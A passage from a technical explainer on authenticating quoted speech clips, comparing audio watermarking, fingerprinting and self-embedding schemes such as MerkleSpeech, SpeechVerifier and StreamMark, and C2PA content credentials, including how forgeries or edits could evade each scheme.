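The lenient check doesn't verify that the payload belongs to the words being spoken. Someone who can write a valid payload into a recording can therefore make a fabricated sentence appear to come from a broadcaster, with a plausible chunk index. The strict check would reject that sentence, but it would also reject genuine speech that a platform had resampled, so a viewer couldn't use the result to tell them apart.

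Reading and writing a payload both require the secret key that selects where the bits go. If the issuer publishes the key so that anyone can check a clip, anyone can also forge payloads that pass the lenient check. Otherwise, people who doubt a clip depend on the issuer to read the mark, as they would with a secret AudioSeal detector. Ono points out that every step after reading the payload uses only public information, but this doesn't help someone who can't read the payload.

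To test what happens when everyone knows where the bits are, Yang and colleagues extracted signed messages from marked speech and wrote them into unrelated recordings. The signature remained valid in 188 of 200 attempts, and only the optional check of the sound detected the copies. Copying a payload from MerkleSpeech would succeed even more easily, because the payload contains no signature of its own and only has to lead to a signed manifest.

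A forger without the key could try to copy the sound of the mark from one recording into another. Zhu and colleagues tested this by subtracting the unmarked version of a recording from the marked one and adding the difference to unrelated speech. The copied mark passed as genuine in 59% of the clips for AudioSeal, none for WavMark and 23% for a third system, Timbre. KeyBound, which makes its mark depend on the surrounding speech, accepted 4% of the copied marks, but it accepted all of them when Zhu and colleagues removed this dependence.

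This test didn't include MerkleSpeech. Its mark would probably be hard to copy this way, because the software rounds each frequency by an amount that depends on the original speech. Adding the same amounts to different speech would usually land on the wrong steps. A forger without the key would find it easier to keep a marked chunk and replace a word in it.

Zhu and colleagues concede that KeyBound doesn't stop every attempt to move a mark, and say that full protection requires authenticating the payload together with a fingerprint of the sound. MerkleSpeech's signed tree connects the two, but only the strict check uses that connection, and the strict check fails after most processing.

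A verifier could get around this if the issuer kept the original recording online. The payload would identify the recording and the chunk index, so the software would not need to do the difficult search through an archive. It could compare the clip with that part of the original, using one of the alignment methods for cross-verification. A fabricated sentence would not match the original words at the position given in its payload.

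### What an arbitrary cut costs

Ono also tested how well the system locates splices, and every score was perfect. For these tests, Ono inserted, removed or muted whole chunks, or combined chunks from two recordings. Every cut fell on a chunk boundary, so the decoder only had to read one undamaged payload after another. Ono says that perfect scores are expected under these conditions and treats the test as a check that the software handles the chunk indices correctly. A real editor cuts where a sentence begins or ends, and a cut at a random sample has a one in 32,000 chance of falling on a chunk boundary.

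The cost of an ordinary cut is easy to calculate. Let *L* be the length of a chunk and *Q* the length of a quotation, with *Q* at least as long as *L*. If the quotation starts at time *x* in the original, it contains a complete chunk only if that chunk starts between *x* and *x* + *Q* − *L*. Chunks start every *L* seconds, so an interval of length *Q* − *L* contains on average (*Q* − *L*)/*L* starting points. Each complete chunk provides *L* seconds of verifiable speech:

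average verifiable time = *L* × (*Q* − *L*)/*L* = *Q* − *L*

With two-second chunks, a ten-second quotation keeps eight verifiable seconds. A three-second quotation keeps one on average, because half of such quotations contain a complete two-second chunk and the rest contain none.

A clip made of several quotations loses an average of two seconds of verifiable speech for each one. The *Panorama* clip joined three quotes in 12 seconds, so if each had lasted at least two seconds, about six seconds would have been verifiable on average. "And I'll be there with you" may take less than two seconds to say. If so, it couldn't contain a complete chunk, and the map wouldn't show that the editors had moved it.

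MerkleSpeech would have done worse on NBC's edit of the Zimmerman call. "He looks black" takes about a second, which is too short to contain a complete chunk, so it would always be unverified. The sentence before it takes perhaps two and a half seconds, so it has about a one-in-four chance of containing one. The map would probably have labeled Zimmerman's genuine words unverified and missed the deletion that changed their meaning.

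All these figures hold only if the decoder can find where the chunks begin. Every cut shifts the boundaries, so the decoder has to search for them again. The search would sometimes find a false payload, which would be recognizable because it would have no manifest.

### Overlapping chunks

Ono suggests overlapping chunks to locate edits more precisely. If a new two-second chunk starts every half-second, a quotation is also more likely to contain a complete one. When chunks of *L* seconds start every *S* seconds, the first complete chunk in a quotation of *Q* seconds begins on average *S*/2 seconds after the quotation starts, and the last ends on average *S*/2 seconds before the quotation ends. The average verifiable time is then *Q* − *S* seconds, provided the quotation is at least *L* + *S* seconds long.

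| Time between chunk starts | Verifiable part of a 3 s quotation | Verifiable part of a 10 s quotation | Bits to hide per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1 s | 8 s | 160 |
| 1 s | 2 s | 9 s | 320 |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 9.5 s | 640 |

The two-second row describes MerkleSpeech as Ono tested it. Overlapping chunks would also leave less speech unverified around a forgery in an otherwise unaltered clip. If someone replaced a quarter of a second of speech, the strict check would leave an average of 2.25 seconds unverified with separate chunks, but only 0.75 seconds if a new chunk started every half-second.

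The extra payloads have to share the same sound. With four payloads at every moment, the marks would take up about four-fifths of the measurements in the band instead of one-fifth. If each mark kept its present strength, the signal-to-noise ratio would drop from 15 decibels to about 9, as low as in Ono's loudest setting. The issuer could instead write each bit in fewer places, but the marks would survive less noise.

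Overlapping only the fingerprints would take less work. Once the decoder has read one payload, the verifier can align the clip with the original and check fingerprints that start every half-second without reading more marks. A half-hour speech would need about 3,600 leaves instead of 900, and each inclusion proof would grow from 10 codes to 12. This would locate edits more finely, but it wouldn't help verify a short quotation that contains no complete payload.

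A shorter payload would help there. The version and the key identifier could go into the manifest, leaving a 64-bit content identifier and a 16-bit chunk index. These take up ten bytes, or 18 bytes (144 bits) with the same eight bytes of error correction. The issuer could then put a complete payload into every second of speech and still hide fewer bits per second than MerkleSpeech does now. A three-second quotation would always contain at least two complete chunks.

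### Finding a deletion from the chunk indices

When a clip contains complete chunks on both sides of a cut, their indices show how much an editor removed. Suppose chunk *i* begins at time *t*ᵢ in the clip and a later chunk *j* begins at *t*ⱼ. In the original, (*j* − *i*) × *L* seconds separate the two starting points. The missing time is the difference between that and the time between them in the clip:

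missing time = (*j* − *i*) × *L* − (*t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ)

For example, chunk 17 begins 1.2 seconds into a clip, and the next readable chunk, number 31, begins at 5.8 seconds. They start 28 seconds apart in the original but only 4.6 seconds apart in the clip, so 23.4 seconds are missing. The cut lies between the end of chunk 17, at 3.2 seconds, and the start of chunk 31. The verifier can listen to chunks 18 to 30 of the original to find out what the editor removed.

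The 2.6 seconds between the readable chunks are unverified because the cut left part of a chunk on either side. A single cut in clean audio leaves less than four seconds unverified, since each part is shorter than two seconds. A longer gap probably means that the editor added other sound or joined more than two pieces, or that noise damaged a mark. The formula then gives only the difference between how much sound the editor removed and how much they added.

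A forger who has the secret key could also hide a deletion by renumbering the chunks. After cutting 23.4 seconds, the forger would write new payloads into the rest of the clip, so that chunks 18, 19 and 20 follow chunk 17. The lenient check would then show one continuous passage from the right recording. The strict check would reject the renumbered chunks, because their fingerprints belong to other leaves of the tree. But an uncut passage would also fail the strict check once a platform had resampled it.

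## Speech that carries a description of itself

Cross-verification needs an archive of the original, and MerkleSpeech needs a repository of manifests. An issuer can avoid both by hiding a description of the speech in the recording itself. The verifier's software then reads the description and compares it with the sound. *Credibility proof for speech content and speaker verification by fragile watermarking* (Cheng and Lee, 2001) proposed an early form of this method, in which the watermark in each short frame of speech depends on the statistics of the frame before it. If someone removes a sentence, the watermark after the cut no longer fits the frame that now precedes it.

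Designers of such systems must decide which changes should destroy the hidden data. A fragile watermark breaks at the slightest change to the waveform, so it can locate an edit exactly, but compression breaks it everywhere. A robust watermark, such as AudioSeal's, should survive as much processing as possible. A semi-fragile watermark should survive harmless processing but break when someone changes the words or the voice.

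### SpeechVerifier's trained fingerprint

SpeechVerifier, a 2025 system whose later version is SpeeCheck, uses a robust watermark to carry a fingerprint of the speech. MerkleSpeech's fingerprints changed too easily under harmless processing. SpeechVerifier instead uses a neural network trained to produce fingerprints that stay the same under compression but change when the words do.

The software first runs the speech through wav2vec 2.0, a network that has learned general features of speech, and gets 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds. A second network processes these numbers, and the software averages the results over windows of 0.4, 1 and 2 seconds. The designers chose these lengths to catch changes to a speech sound, a word and a phrase, although a speech sound typically lasts only about a tenth of a second. The software then combines all the windows into 256 numbers and records whether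 each is positive, which gives a 256-bit fingerprint. Without the windows, the share of harmlessly processed clips that passed fell from 99.8% to 74%, and the share of tampered clips that passed rose from 0.2% to 12%.

For training, the designers made harmless and tampered versions of 5,000 recordings. The harmless versions had gone through compression, resampling or noise suppression. In the tampered ones, the designers had deleted, inserted, replaced, muted or reordered speech, or changed the voice. Training reduces the following quantity:

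loss = −ln [ e^(*p*/0.05) / ( e^(*p*/0.05) + Σ e^(*n*/0.05) ) ]

Here *p* is the similarity between the original and a harmless version, and each *n* is the similarity between the original and a tampered version. With one tampered version and *p* at 0.95, the loss is 0.69 if *n* is also 0.95, 0.13 if *n* is 0.85, and almost zero if *n* is 0.45. The network therefore learns to give tampered versions lower similarity scores than harmless ones, even when they sound nearly the same as the original. Without this training, the scores of harmless and tampered versions overlapped, because the scores depended on how much the sound had changed and not on the kind of change.

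To hide the fingerprint, the software divides the recording into 16 equal segments and uses AudioSeal to write 16 bits into each. A verifier's software reads these bits, computes a new fingerprint from the sound, and counts the bits that differ (the Hamming distance). It accepts the clip if the distance is 42 or less. Two unrelated fingerprints differ in 128 bits on average, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

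The designers tested the system on 500 clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews that also supplied the training data, and 500 from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The clips were 2 to 20 seconds long. On VoxCeleb, the system accepted every clip after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, resampling or noise suppression, and rejected nearly every tampered clip. On LibriSpeech, it accepted 99% of the clips processed in these harmless ways and rejected 98% of the tampered ones.

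These results are excellent, but the smallest edits altered about 10% of a clip. That is one second of a ten-second clip, about four times the length of a quickly spoken "not".

The SpeeCheck demonstration includes ten clips with more realistic forgeries, along with the codes for each clip. The fingerprint and the hidden bits differed by 1 to 22 bits before tampering and by 100 to 135 afterwards. But when "the suspect is innocent" became "the suspect is guilty", the new fingerprint differed from the one hidden in the original by only 16 bits, well under the threshold. The system still raised an alarm because it could read only the first of the 16 hidden messages correctly, probably because "guilty" is shorter than "innocent" and the segments no longer lined up with the messages.

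A replacement of the same length would damage only the few messages underneath it, so the distance might stay near or below 42. In the other three clips with a replaced word, the change in the fingerprint alone exceeded the threshold.

Compression could also cause false alarms. The designers tested MP3 but not the other common formats. Liu and Cernak (2026), in *StreamMark*, found that only 57% of AudioSeal's message bits were correct after Opus, a format that many online calls use. They had trained their own copy of AudioSeal, so the released version may do better. Li and colleagues measured 73% after AAC. If SpeechVerifier's hidden bits had the same error rates, about 110 of the 256 would be wrong after Opus and 69 after AAC. In either case, the system would reject genuine speech as tampered.

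### Quoting a third of the speech

SpeechVerifier gives one verdict per clip and doesn't locate edits, which its designers acknowledge. It also can't verify an honest quotation, which would fail just as a forgery would. Suppose a politician publishes an 18-second statement and a news programme quotes six seconds of it. Each hidden message fills 1.125 seconds, so the quotation contains four or five complete messages, or at most 80 of the 256 bits. The software treats the clip as a complete recording, so it divides the six seconds into 16 new segments and reads the wrong bits. Even with the right boundaries, it would recover only part of a fingerprint that describes all 18 seconds, and the clip would contain nothing to compare it with.

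The designers count deletion as tampering, so the system does what they intended. This suits a short statement that people should hear in full, but not a long speech. If Trump's 71-minute speech carried one fingerprint, each message would span almost four and a half minutes, and the *Panorama* clip would contain pieces of only two messages.

An issuer could give each short block of speech its own fingerprint. The block's length would depend on how quickly AudioSeal's messages can be read. Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured this on short segments for *LinGuard*, a design for signing transcripts of speech. They needed about 0.2 seconds per message in clean speech, and 0.3 seconds with faint noise, to keep errors to at most one bit in a thousand. At 0.3 seconds each, sixteen messages would need a block of 4.8 seconds. By the same calculation as for MerkleSpeech's chunks, a ten-second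 quotation would keep 5.2 verifiable seconds on average, and a three-second quotation would keep none.

The measurement also casts doubt on SpeechVerifier's minimum length of two seconds, because each message gets only an eighth of a second in a clip that short.

### Watermarks that should break

Liu and Cernak's StreamMark uses a fixed 16-bit message hidden in the speech instead of a fingerprint, and damage to the message indicates tampering. During training, the software measures the error in the message after a harmless change, such as noise, filtering or cropping, and after a malicious one. It adds the first error to the loss and subtracts the second, so the network learns to make the message survive harmless changes but not malicious ones.

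More than 99.8% of the bits were correct after Opus compression, and 99.97% after cropping removed 70% of the recording. At least 98% were correct after processing by programs that made the speech sound brighter, or as if it came from a broadcast or a telephone. After voice cloning, voice conversion or neural speech editing, about half were correct, the same as random guessing.

Liu and Cernak conclude that the mark reacts to changes in meaning or identity. Their test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that generating a new waveform destroys the mark, because the three malicious programs all generated new waveforms while the harmless ones adjusted an existing one. A neural codec that changed no words might also destroy the mark, but they didn't test one.

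StreamMark also tolerates cropping so well that deleting "not" would almost certainly go unnoticed. Its decoder averages over the whole clip, so the message would probably still be readable after a forger pasted one new word into a marked recording.

Yoon and Toda (2025), in *Neural Semi-fragile Watermarking for Proactive Deepfake Speech Detection*, tried to make a watermark that breaks when someone mixes marked recordings. In training, their software either switched between two differently marked copies of the same speech in pieces of about 0.17 seconds or laid one copy over the other, and the detector learned to reject the result. When the detector had to tell marked from unmarked speech, its equal error rate was below 0.5% after MP3 or Opus compression, but 33% after a filter removed the sound below 1,000 hertz.

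Such a detector might flag a join between two watermarked speeches, which AudioSeal's presence map would miss. But Yoon and Toda tested it on cloned and converted voices, and their training examples contain far more mixing than a news clip with one join between two sentences.

### Hiding a compressed copy

A fingerprint can reveal that a recording changed, but not what the speaker originally said. To recover that, the recording has to carry a copy of its own content, a technique called self-embedding. *A Training-Free Proactive Defense Against Partial Speech Manipulation via Self-Embedding Steganography* (Özer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural codec that compresses speech to fewer than 1,000 bits per second. Earlier self-embedding designs used older codecs that needed at least 2,400.

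The software hides the compressed copy in the least significant bits of the audio. A typical recording stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. If a sample is 1,204 and the next bit to hide is 1, the software changes the sample to 1,205. Nobody can hear this difference. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold 16,000 hidden bits per second.

The codec, SNAC, produces about 980 bits for one second of speech, and the software adds a 64-bit pattern that marks where a copy begins:

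980 + 64 = 1,044 bits per copy

16,000 / 1,044 = 15.3

One second of speech therefore has room for 15 complete copies of its description, each about 65 milliseconds long. The software reads the description by taking a majority vote on each bit across all the copies. A forged word lasting a quarter of a second can damage at most five copies, and the other ten are enough to recover every bit.

The software then decodes the description into sound. It aligns this reconstruction with the clip by dynamic time warping and measures how much the two differ at each moment. A large difference suggests that someone changed the clip.

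Özer, Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,480 recordings with three codecs in *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026). They replaced words with real or synthetic speech, deleted a word, or inserted one from the same or another speaker. The table shows the EER for deciding whether a clip had been edited and the AUC for locating the edited frames, where an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

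| Edit | EER, SNAC | EER, TAAE | AUC, SNAC | AUC, TAAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with real speech | 8.6% | 28.4% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Replacement with synthetic speech | 10.7% | 29.1% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Deletion | 18.6% | 36.2% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Insertion, same speaker | 18.5% | 33.5% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Insertion, different speaker | 19.4% | 33.3% | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The third codec, SemantiCodec, performed about as well as SNAC. In every test the software recovered the hidden description without any bit errors, so all the errors came from comparing the reconstruction with the clip. The reconstruction is intelligible but rough. With SNAC it scored 1.75 on PESQ, out of a possible 4.64, so even an untouched recording differs noticeably from its reconstruction. TAAE does worse because it generates natural-sounding speech that follows the original less closely. Hiding two or four bits per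 sample, which made room for more copies, barely changed the results.

Short edits are hard to distinguish from these differences. In the first paper, Özer and colleagues got EERs between 9% and 10% when they replaced single words, and about 5% when they replaced two words. The EER was above 20% for replacements shorter than 0.1 seconds and dropped below 10% only for those longer than 0.3 seconds.

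### Recovering a deleted word

Deletions were the hardest edits to locate, with an AUC of about 0.66. But the reconstruction still contains the deleted word, because the hidden description covers the whole original. If an editor deletes "not" from "We will not raise taxes", a verifier can play the reconstruction and hear the "not".

The low score probably comes more from dynamic time warping than from the hidden description. The alignment can't skip the missing word, so no stretch of the clip stands out. An alignment that allows skips, like the one Lei and colleagues used, might do better, although they compared clips with real originals rather than rough reconstructions.

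Software could use a quotation to restore the speech around it. The description of a ten-second recording has 9,864 bits and fills about 0.6 seconds, so a quotation of one third of the recording would contain four or five complete copies, each describing all ten seconds. Özer and colleagues didn't test cropped clips, but the pattern at the start of each copy should let the software find one wherever the quotation begins.

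This doesn't work for a quotation from a long speech, because a copy always takes up about 6% of the recording. One copy of Trump's speech would fill more than four minutes. The issuer could instead hide in each part of the speech a description of the two minutes around it. With four hidden bits per sample, which did not lower the PESQ score, this description would fit into 1.8 seconds of sound. The *Panorama* clip might then have carried the sentence about marching "peacefully and patriotically", which Trump spoke soon after the first two quotes. But a short quote would have room for only one or two copies, too few for a majority vote to repair much damage.

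For comparison, Özer and colleagues also hid a cryptographic hash of each short segment in the least significant bits. The EER was near zero and the AUC was above 0.999 for every kind of edit, including deletions. A hash either matches or doesn't, so the check doesn't depend on a rough reconstruction of the speech. But a hash can't be turned back into speech, so a verifier would learn where the edit was but not what had been there. An issuer could hide both hashes and a compressed copy of the speech. According to Özer and colleagues, a speech system from 2015 did this, using the hashes to find damaged frames and the compressed copy to repair them.

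### Why compression erases the copy

Özer and colleagues applied no compression, noise or other processing to their clips, and describe their results as what is possible under ideal conditions. Uploading a clip to a social media platform would almost certainly destroy the hidden copy.

An MP3 encoder stores rounded measurements of the frequencies in a sound. The player builds new samples from them, which sound nearly the same but have slightly different values. A sample of 1,205 might come back as 1,198, changing its last bit from 1 to 0. Across the recording, about half of the last bits would be wrong, which is no better than chance. The majority vote can't help, because compression damages all the copies equally. Resampling does the same. Even lowering the volume by 10% changes 1,205 to 1,084.5, which has to be rounded to a whole number.

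The same weakness affects similar systems for images. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on recovering altered pictures, explains that these systems use the least significant bits because they have so much data to hide. It also explains that image systems usually store the description of one block in another block, so the content is lost if someone alters both. The speech system avoids this problem because every copy describes the entire recording.

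A more robust watermark would hold far less data. MerkleSpeech hides 160 bits per second, so hiding a single SNAC copy of one second of speech would take about six seconds of audio. Özer and colleagues plan to try semi-fragile watermarks and further compression of the description.

Hiding text would take much less space. At 150 words a minute, an uncompressed transcript needs roughly 120 bits per second, which would just fit. A listener could use the transcript to recover a missing "not", but couldn't recover the speaker's voice from it.

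### Hiding the sound in the picture

Speeches often circulate as video, and the picture has much more room for hidden data than the sound. In *Cross-Modal Watermarking for Authentic Audio Recovery and Tamper Localization*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) hide the audio in the picture and leave the soundtrack unchanged. Their software turns each video frame's 40 milliseconds of sound into a spectrogram, a chart of each frequency's strength over time. A neural network then blends the chart faintly into the frame. The network is invertible, so the verifier's software can recover the sound by estimating some data that the issuer's software had to discard and then running the network backwards. It then compares the recovered speech with the soundtrack.

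A forger who replaces words may also alter the speaker's mouth to match, which erases part of the hidden sound. To prepare for this, Kim and colleagues put unmarked patches back into the picture during training, especially over faces. They tested the result on five-second clips from 312 videos, replacing 10% to 30% of the soundtrack and changing the lips with MuseTalk. The software located replaced speech with an IoU of 0.97 when the new words came from the same speaker's recordings and 0.95 when they came from a voice clone. AudioSeal scored 0.94 and 0.92 on the same clips. The recovered speech scored 3.18 on PESQ, much better than SNAC's reconstructions. Without the patches in training, the IoU fell to 0.60 and most of the speech was too damaged to recover.

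Because each frame carries its own sound, the method should work on a quotation of almost any length. But it can't reveal a deletion if the editor cuts the picture and sound together, since every remaining frame still matches its soundtrack. Like Shahid and Roy's QR codes, it can't protect an audio-only clip. Kim and colleagues report no test of video compression, so it is unknown whether the hidden sound would survive an upload.

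The table compares what a verifier could recover if the file had not been compressed.

| Hidden description | What it can restore | What happens if someone quotes one third |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechVerifier's fingerprint | Nothing | The quotation fails like a forgery |
| Hashes of short segments | Nothing | Most segments should still match |
| Compressed copies of the whole speech | A rough version of all the speech, including deleted words | The copies should restore the other two thirds |
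| Sound in the video frames | A clearer version of replaced speech | Only the quoted third is recoverable |

### Who vouches for the description

A match between a clip and its hidden description shows only that the clip has not changed much since someone added the description, not who added it. A forger could edit a speech, run the result through the same software, and publish a recording that matches its hidden description. This would be easy if the description were stored in the least significant bits, because anyone can rewrite them. It would also be possible with SpeechVerifier if the forger had its fingerprint network, since the AudioSeal generator is public.

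MerkleSpeech avoids this problem because the issuer signs the fingerprints. In a self-embedding system, the issuer could likewise sign the description. A 64-byte signature, the size used in Asymmetric Phase Coding, would make the description of a ten-second recording only about 5% longer. The verifier would then have a signed rough copy of the speech and could trust it even if the clip around it was edited. The verifier would still need a reliable way to learn the issuer's public key.

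AudioSeal has too little room for the signature that Faziludeen and colleagues use. The signature is of a type that should resist quantum computers, and it takes 666 bytes. At 16 bits per 0.3 seconds, hiding it would take 100 seconds of speech. They therefore keep the signature in a database and hide only a 256-bit hash, which the verifier uses to look it up. Verification then still depends on a database, which a self-describing recording was supposed to make unnecessary.

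The LinGuard system signs the words of a recording, not the sound. Speech recognition software transcribes the original, and the issuer signs the transcript together with a description of the speaker's voice. The verifier's software transcribes the clip and checks the signature against the new transcript. Noise and compression don't matter as long as the software still transcribes the same words, but deleting a word such as "not" makes the check fail.

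But the two transcripts have to be identical apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. Faziludeen and colleagues found that the watermark barely affected speech recognition, with 2.92% of words wrong compared with 2.89% in unmarked speech. They didn't measure how often the software produces exactly the same transcript before and after ordinary processing. A genuine recording would fail if the software got one word wrong or if someone quoted only a third of the recording. The database doesn't store the transcript, so the verifier couldn't see which words differed.

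## How C2PA records the cutting of a clip

A verifier can read a signed record of how a clip was made instead of examining its sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which the BBC, Adobe, Microsoft and three other organisations founded in 2021, publishes a standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. C2PA released version 2.3 of the standard, *Content Credentials*, in December 2025. By July 2026 it was citing version 2.4 in *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, publishers and platforms.

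### What a manifest contains

A C2PA manifest contains statements, called assertions, about a file. The software that makes the manifest, such as an audio editor, hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim. This lets a verifier detect later changes to the assertions or the claim.

One assertion must be a hard binding, a cryptographic hash of the file's data that ties the manifest to one exact file. The hash can leave out the space the manifest occupies, because the software can't hash a manifest it hasn't finished.

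Other assertions list the editor's actions, using about 30 standard names. "Trimmed" means the editor removed sound from the start or end, and "deleted" can describe a removal from anywhere else. "Transcoded" means software re-encoded the file. The manifest also lists the source files, which C2PA calls ingredients. A file the editor opened and changed is a parent, and one the editor placed in another project is a component.

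According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, the signature usually comes from the vendor of the software or hardware that produced the manifest, not from the person who made the edit. The specification adds an optional assertion that lets a person or organisation prove they control a digital identity and state what they did to the file.

### A 12-second clip from a one-hour speech

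Suppose a broadcaster publishes a one-hour speech as an audio file with a manifest. The manifest contains a hash of the whole file and a "created" action. The broadcaster signs the manifest if it has its own signing key, and otherwise its software supplier does. A listener who downloads the file can check that nobody has changed it since it was signed, and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

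An editor then imports the speech into software that follows the standard, keeps seven seconds from 10:00 and five seconds from 50:00, and exports them as a 12-second clip. The software can check the broadcaster's hash and signature during the import and record the result. It then hashes the new file and signs a new manifest, which should also include a copy of the broadcaster's manifest. The most complete record of the edit would have these entries:

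| Time in clip | Action | Ingredient | Part of the ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 s | Placed | The broadcaster's speech | 10:00–10:07 |
| 7–12 s | Placed | The broadcaster's speech | 50:00–50:05 |

This record is effectively a verification map, and it shows that the editor left out 39 minutes and 53 seconds between the excerpts. But it comes from the editor's software, not from a comparison of the two recordings.

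A listener can check that the clip hasn't changed since the export, which vendor or organisation signed it, and that the broadcaster's signature on the older manifest is valid. However, the hash in that older manifest covers the one-hour file, which the listener doesn't have. C2PA defines the newest manifest in a file as the one whose bindings software can validate. Nothing in the clip therefore proves that its 12 seconds come from the speech. A forger who could get a signature from a modified editing program could name the speech as an ingredient and attach an invented sentence.

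The record is still useful to someone who can get the original recording of the speech. Cross-verification begins with finding that recording, and the manifest identifies it and gives the times to compare.

When the editor uploads the clip, the platform re-encodes it and strips the manifest, leaving no signature for a listener to check. Keeping the old manifest would not help, because its hash would not match the re-encoded audio. A platform that supports the standard could instead sign a third manifest that lists the uploaded clip as an ingredient and records a "transcoded" action. Listeners would then have to trust the platform's statement that it had changed nothing else.

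### Which parts of the record are compulsory

The times in the table above are optional. C2PA's rules for the editor's manifest are as follows.

| Entry | Status |
|---|---|
| Hash of the exported file | Required |
| A first action, either "created" or "opened" | Required |
| A link from "opened" or "placed" to an ingredient | Required |
| A copy of the ingredient's own manifest | Recommended |
| The part of the ingredient that the editor used | Recommended |
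| The time range of each edit | Recommended if the software can record it |
| A statement that the list of actions is complete | Recommended |

Software could therefore describe the 12-second clip with two actions, "opened" and "edited", and no times. The manifest would be valid, but a listener would learn only that someone had changed the speech. The listener would learn little more from two "placed" actions without times. Under the standard, the order of actions after the first has no meaning, so the listener couldn't tell which excerpt came first.

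C2PA's guide explains that some editing tools don't work with clearly defined regions, so they can't always record the regions they edit. This exception is reasonable for a paintbrush but weak for software that cuts speech, which has to know where each piece starts and ends to play it. The guide's audio example is a vocal phrase that AI replaced between 68 and 72 seconds, which shows that the format can hold start and end times. Recording them for every cut would take little extra work.

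The *allActionsIncluded* field, which states whether the list of actions is complete, matters just as much. If it is missing, software should assume that the editor may have done things that aren't on the list. Without this field, a list with only a harmless "trimmed" entry doesn't rule out that the editor also deleted a "not" from the speech.

The signer may not vouch for the list of edits, even if it is detailed. A C2PA claim has two sets of assertions, "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes the created ones to the signer. The gathered ones come from elsewhere, such as a person typing into a form, and the signer doesn't vouch for them. Since version 2.3, software may put edit actions in the gathered set. A player that didn't show which set an action was in would give an editor's typed note the same weight as a cut the software recorded itself.

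### Hash trees for streamed media

A single hash is awkward for streaming, because a player would have to download the whole file before it could check any of it. Streaming services divide a programme into short fragments, and C2PA lets the issuer hash each fragment and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. A player can then check each fragment as it arrives.

This resembles the partial verification that a quotation needs, but the leaves are hashes of compressed audio, so they no longer match once the audio is re-encoded. If an editor copied complete fragments without decoding them, a verifier could still check them against the tree. But most editing programs decode the sound, cut it and encode it again, and the platform then re-encodes it. MerkleSpeech uses fingerprints of the sound for its leaves, but these also failed to match after most processing.

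### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA uses soft bindings to recover stripped metadata. A soft binding is either a watermark in the file or a fingerprint computed from it. The issuer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Software that finds a clip without a manifest reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint, then uses it to retrieve the manifest from the repository.

The listener can check the signature on the recovered manifest, but its hard binding still fails because the platform has replaced the bytes. The soft-binding match shows that the clip carries a certain mark or sounds similar to a certain file. C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. Like MerkleSpeech's lenient check, a soft binding doesn't rule out a replaced word.

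A soft binding can contain a separate value for each stretch of a file. In an example in the specification, one value covers the first 133 seconds of a file and another covers the next 112. An issuer could likewise list a fingerprint for every second of a speech, and a verifier could compare a clip with these signed fingerprints to draw a verification map.

However, the standard doesn't require separate values, and it uses soft bindings to find manifests, not to report on individual stretches. After finding a manifest, the software must confirm that all the soft binding assertions in it match the ones used for the search. This rule could exclude quotations, because a 12-second clip would match only a few of 3,600 one-second fingerprints. C2PA leaves the details of matching to each fingerprinting method, so whether this counts as a match depends on the method.

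The editor also has to decide which manifest the clip should point to. If the broadcaster watermarked the speech, both excerpts still carry that watermark, which points to the broadcaster's manifest. That manifest was made before the edit, so it doesn't record the edit. To make the edit history recoverable, the editor's software would have to add its own watermark.

Simmons and Winograd consider it an advantage that a later user can overwrite the ATSC broadcast watermark, because a news report with borrowed footage then leads to one manifest for the whole report. But overwriting the watermark also erases the original's time codes, which are independent evidence of where the excerpts came from. A verifier would then have only the editor's record.

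### The proposal for broadcast media

Simmons and Winograd, who work for the watermarking company Verance, proposed in 2024 to combine C2PA manifests with ATSC's time codes. In their example, a viewer records the evening news from a television's HDMI connection and posts 20 seconds of it. Only the decoded picture and sound leave the device, so the recording can't include a manifest, but it does keep the ATSC watermark.

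Under their proposal, the broadcaster keeps its own copy of the programme, divided into fragments, with a signed hash tree for each part of the programme. When a platform receives the viewer's clip, it takes these steps:

1. It reads the time codes at the start and end of the clip.
2. It uses the watermark to fetch the manifest, and checks that an approved broadcaster signed it.
3. It collects the fragments between the two time codes from the broadcaster's copy.
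4. It can check each fragment against the hash tree, and builds a clean version of the clip from them.

This avoids the problem of re-encoding because the platform checks the broadcaster's fragments, not the viewer's. The check does not directly verify the words in the viewer's clip. Simmons and Winograd suggest that the platform could publish the clean version beside the upload, replace the upload with it, let the uploader choose between them, compare the two automatically, or send both to a moderator.

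Replacing the upload with the broadcaster's audio would defeat some forgeries without detecting them. If someone had changed "will not" to "will now", the platform would publish the broadcaster's "will not". But the replacement would also erase an honest uploader's spoken commentary. Automatically comparing the upload with the broadcaster's audio suits partial verification better, and the alignment methods for cross-verification could do this.

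The 12-second clip joins two excerpts, so ATSC's interval code would jump from about 404 to 2,000 at the splice. A platform that read only the first and last codes would assemble 40 minutes of speech. ATSC's rules prevent this if the software applies them throughout the clip, because they end a watermarked segment wherever the codes stop rising by one. The platform could then build a clean version of each excerpt and show the gap between them. Segment edges are too imprecise to reveal a deleted "not", so detecting one would require the watermark's finer timing or a comparison of the sound.

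Simmons and Winograd describe a design but don't report a trial of the complete system. In 2024, they thought signing live broadcasts was difficult because keeping the key in secure hardware would probably cause too much delay, and keeping it on ordinary streaming servers would not be safe. The January 2026 edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials* contains two methods for signing live video segment by segment.

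### Support in 2025 and 2026

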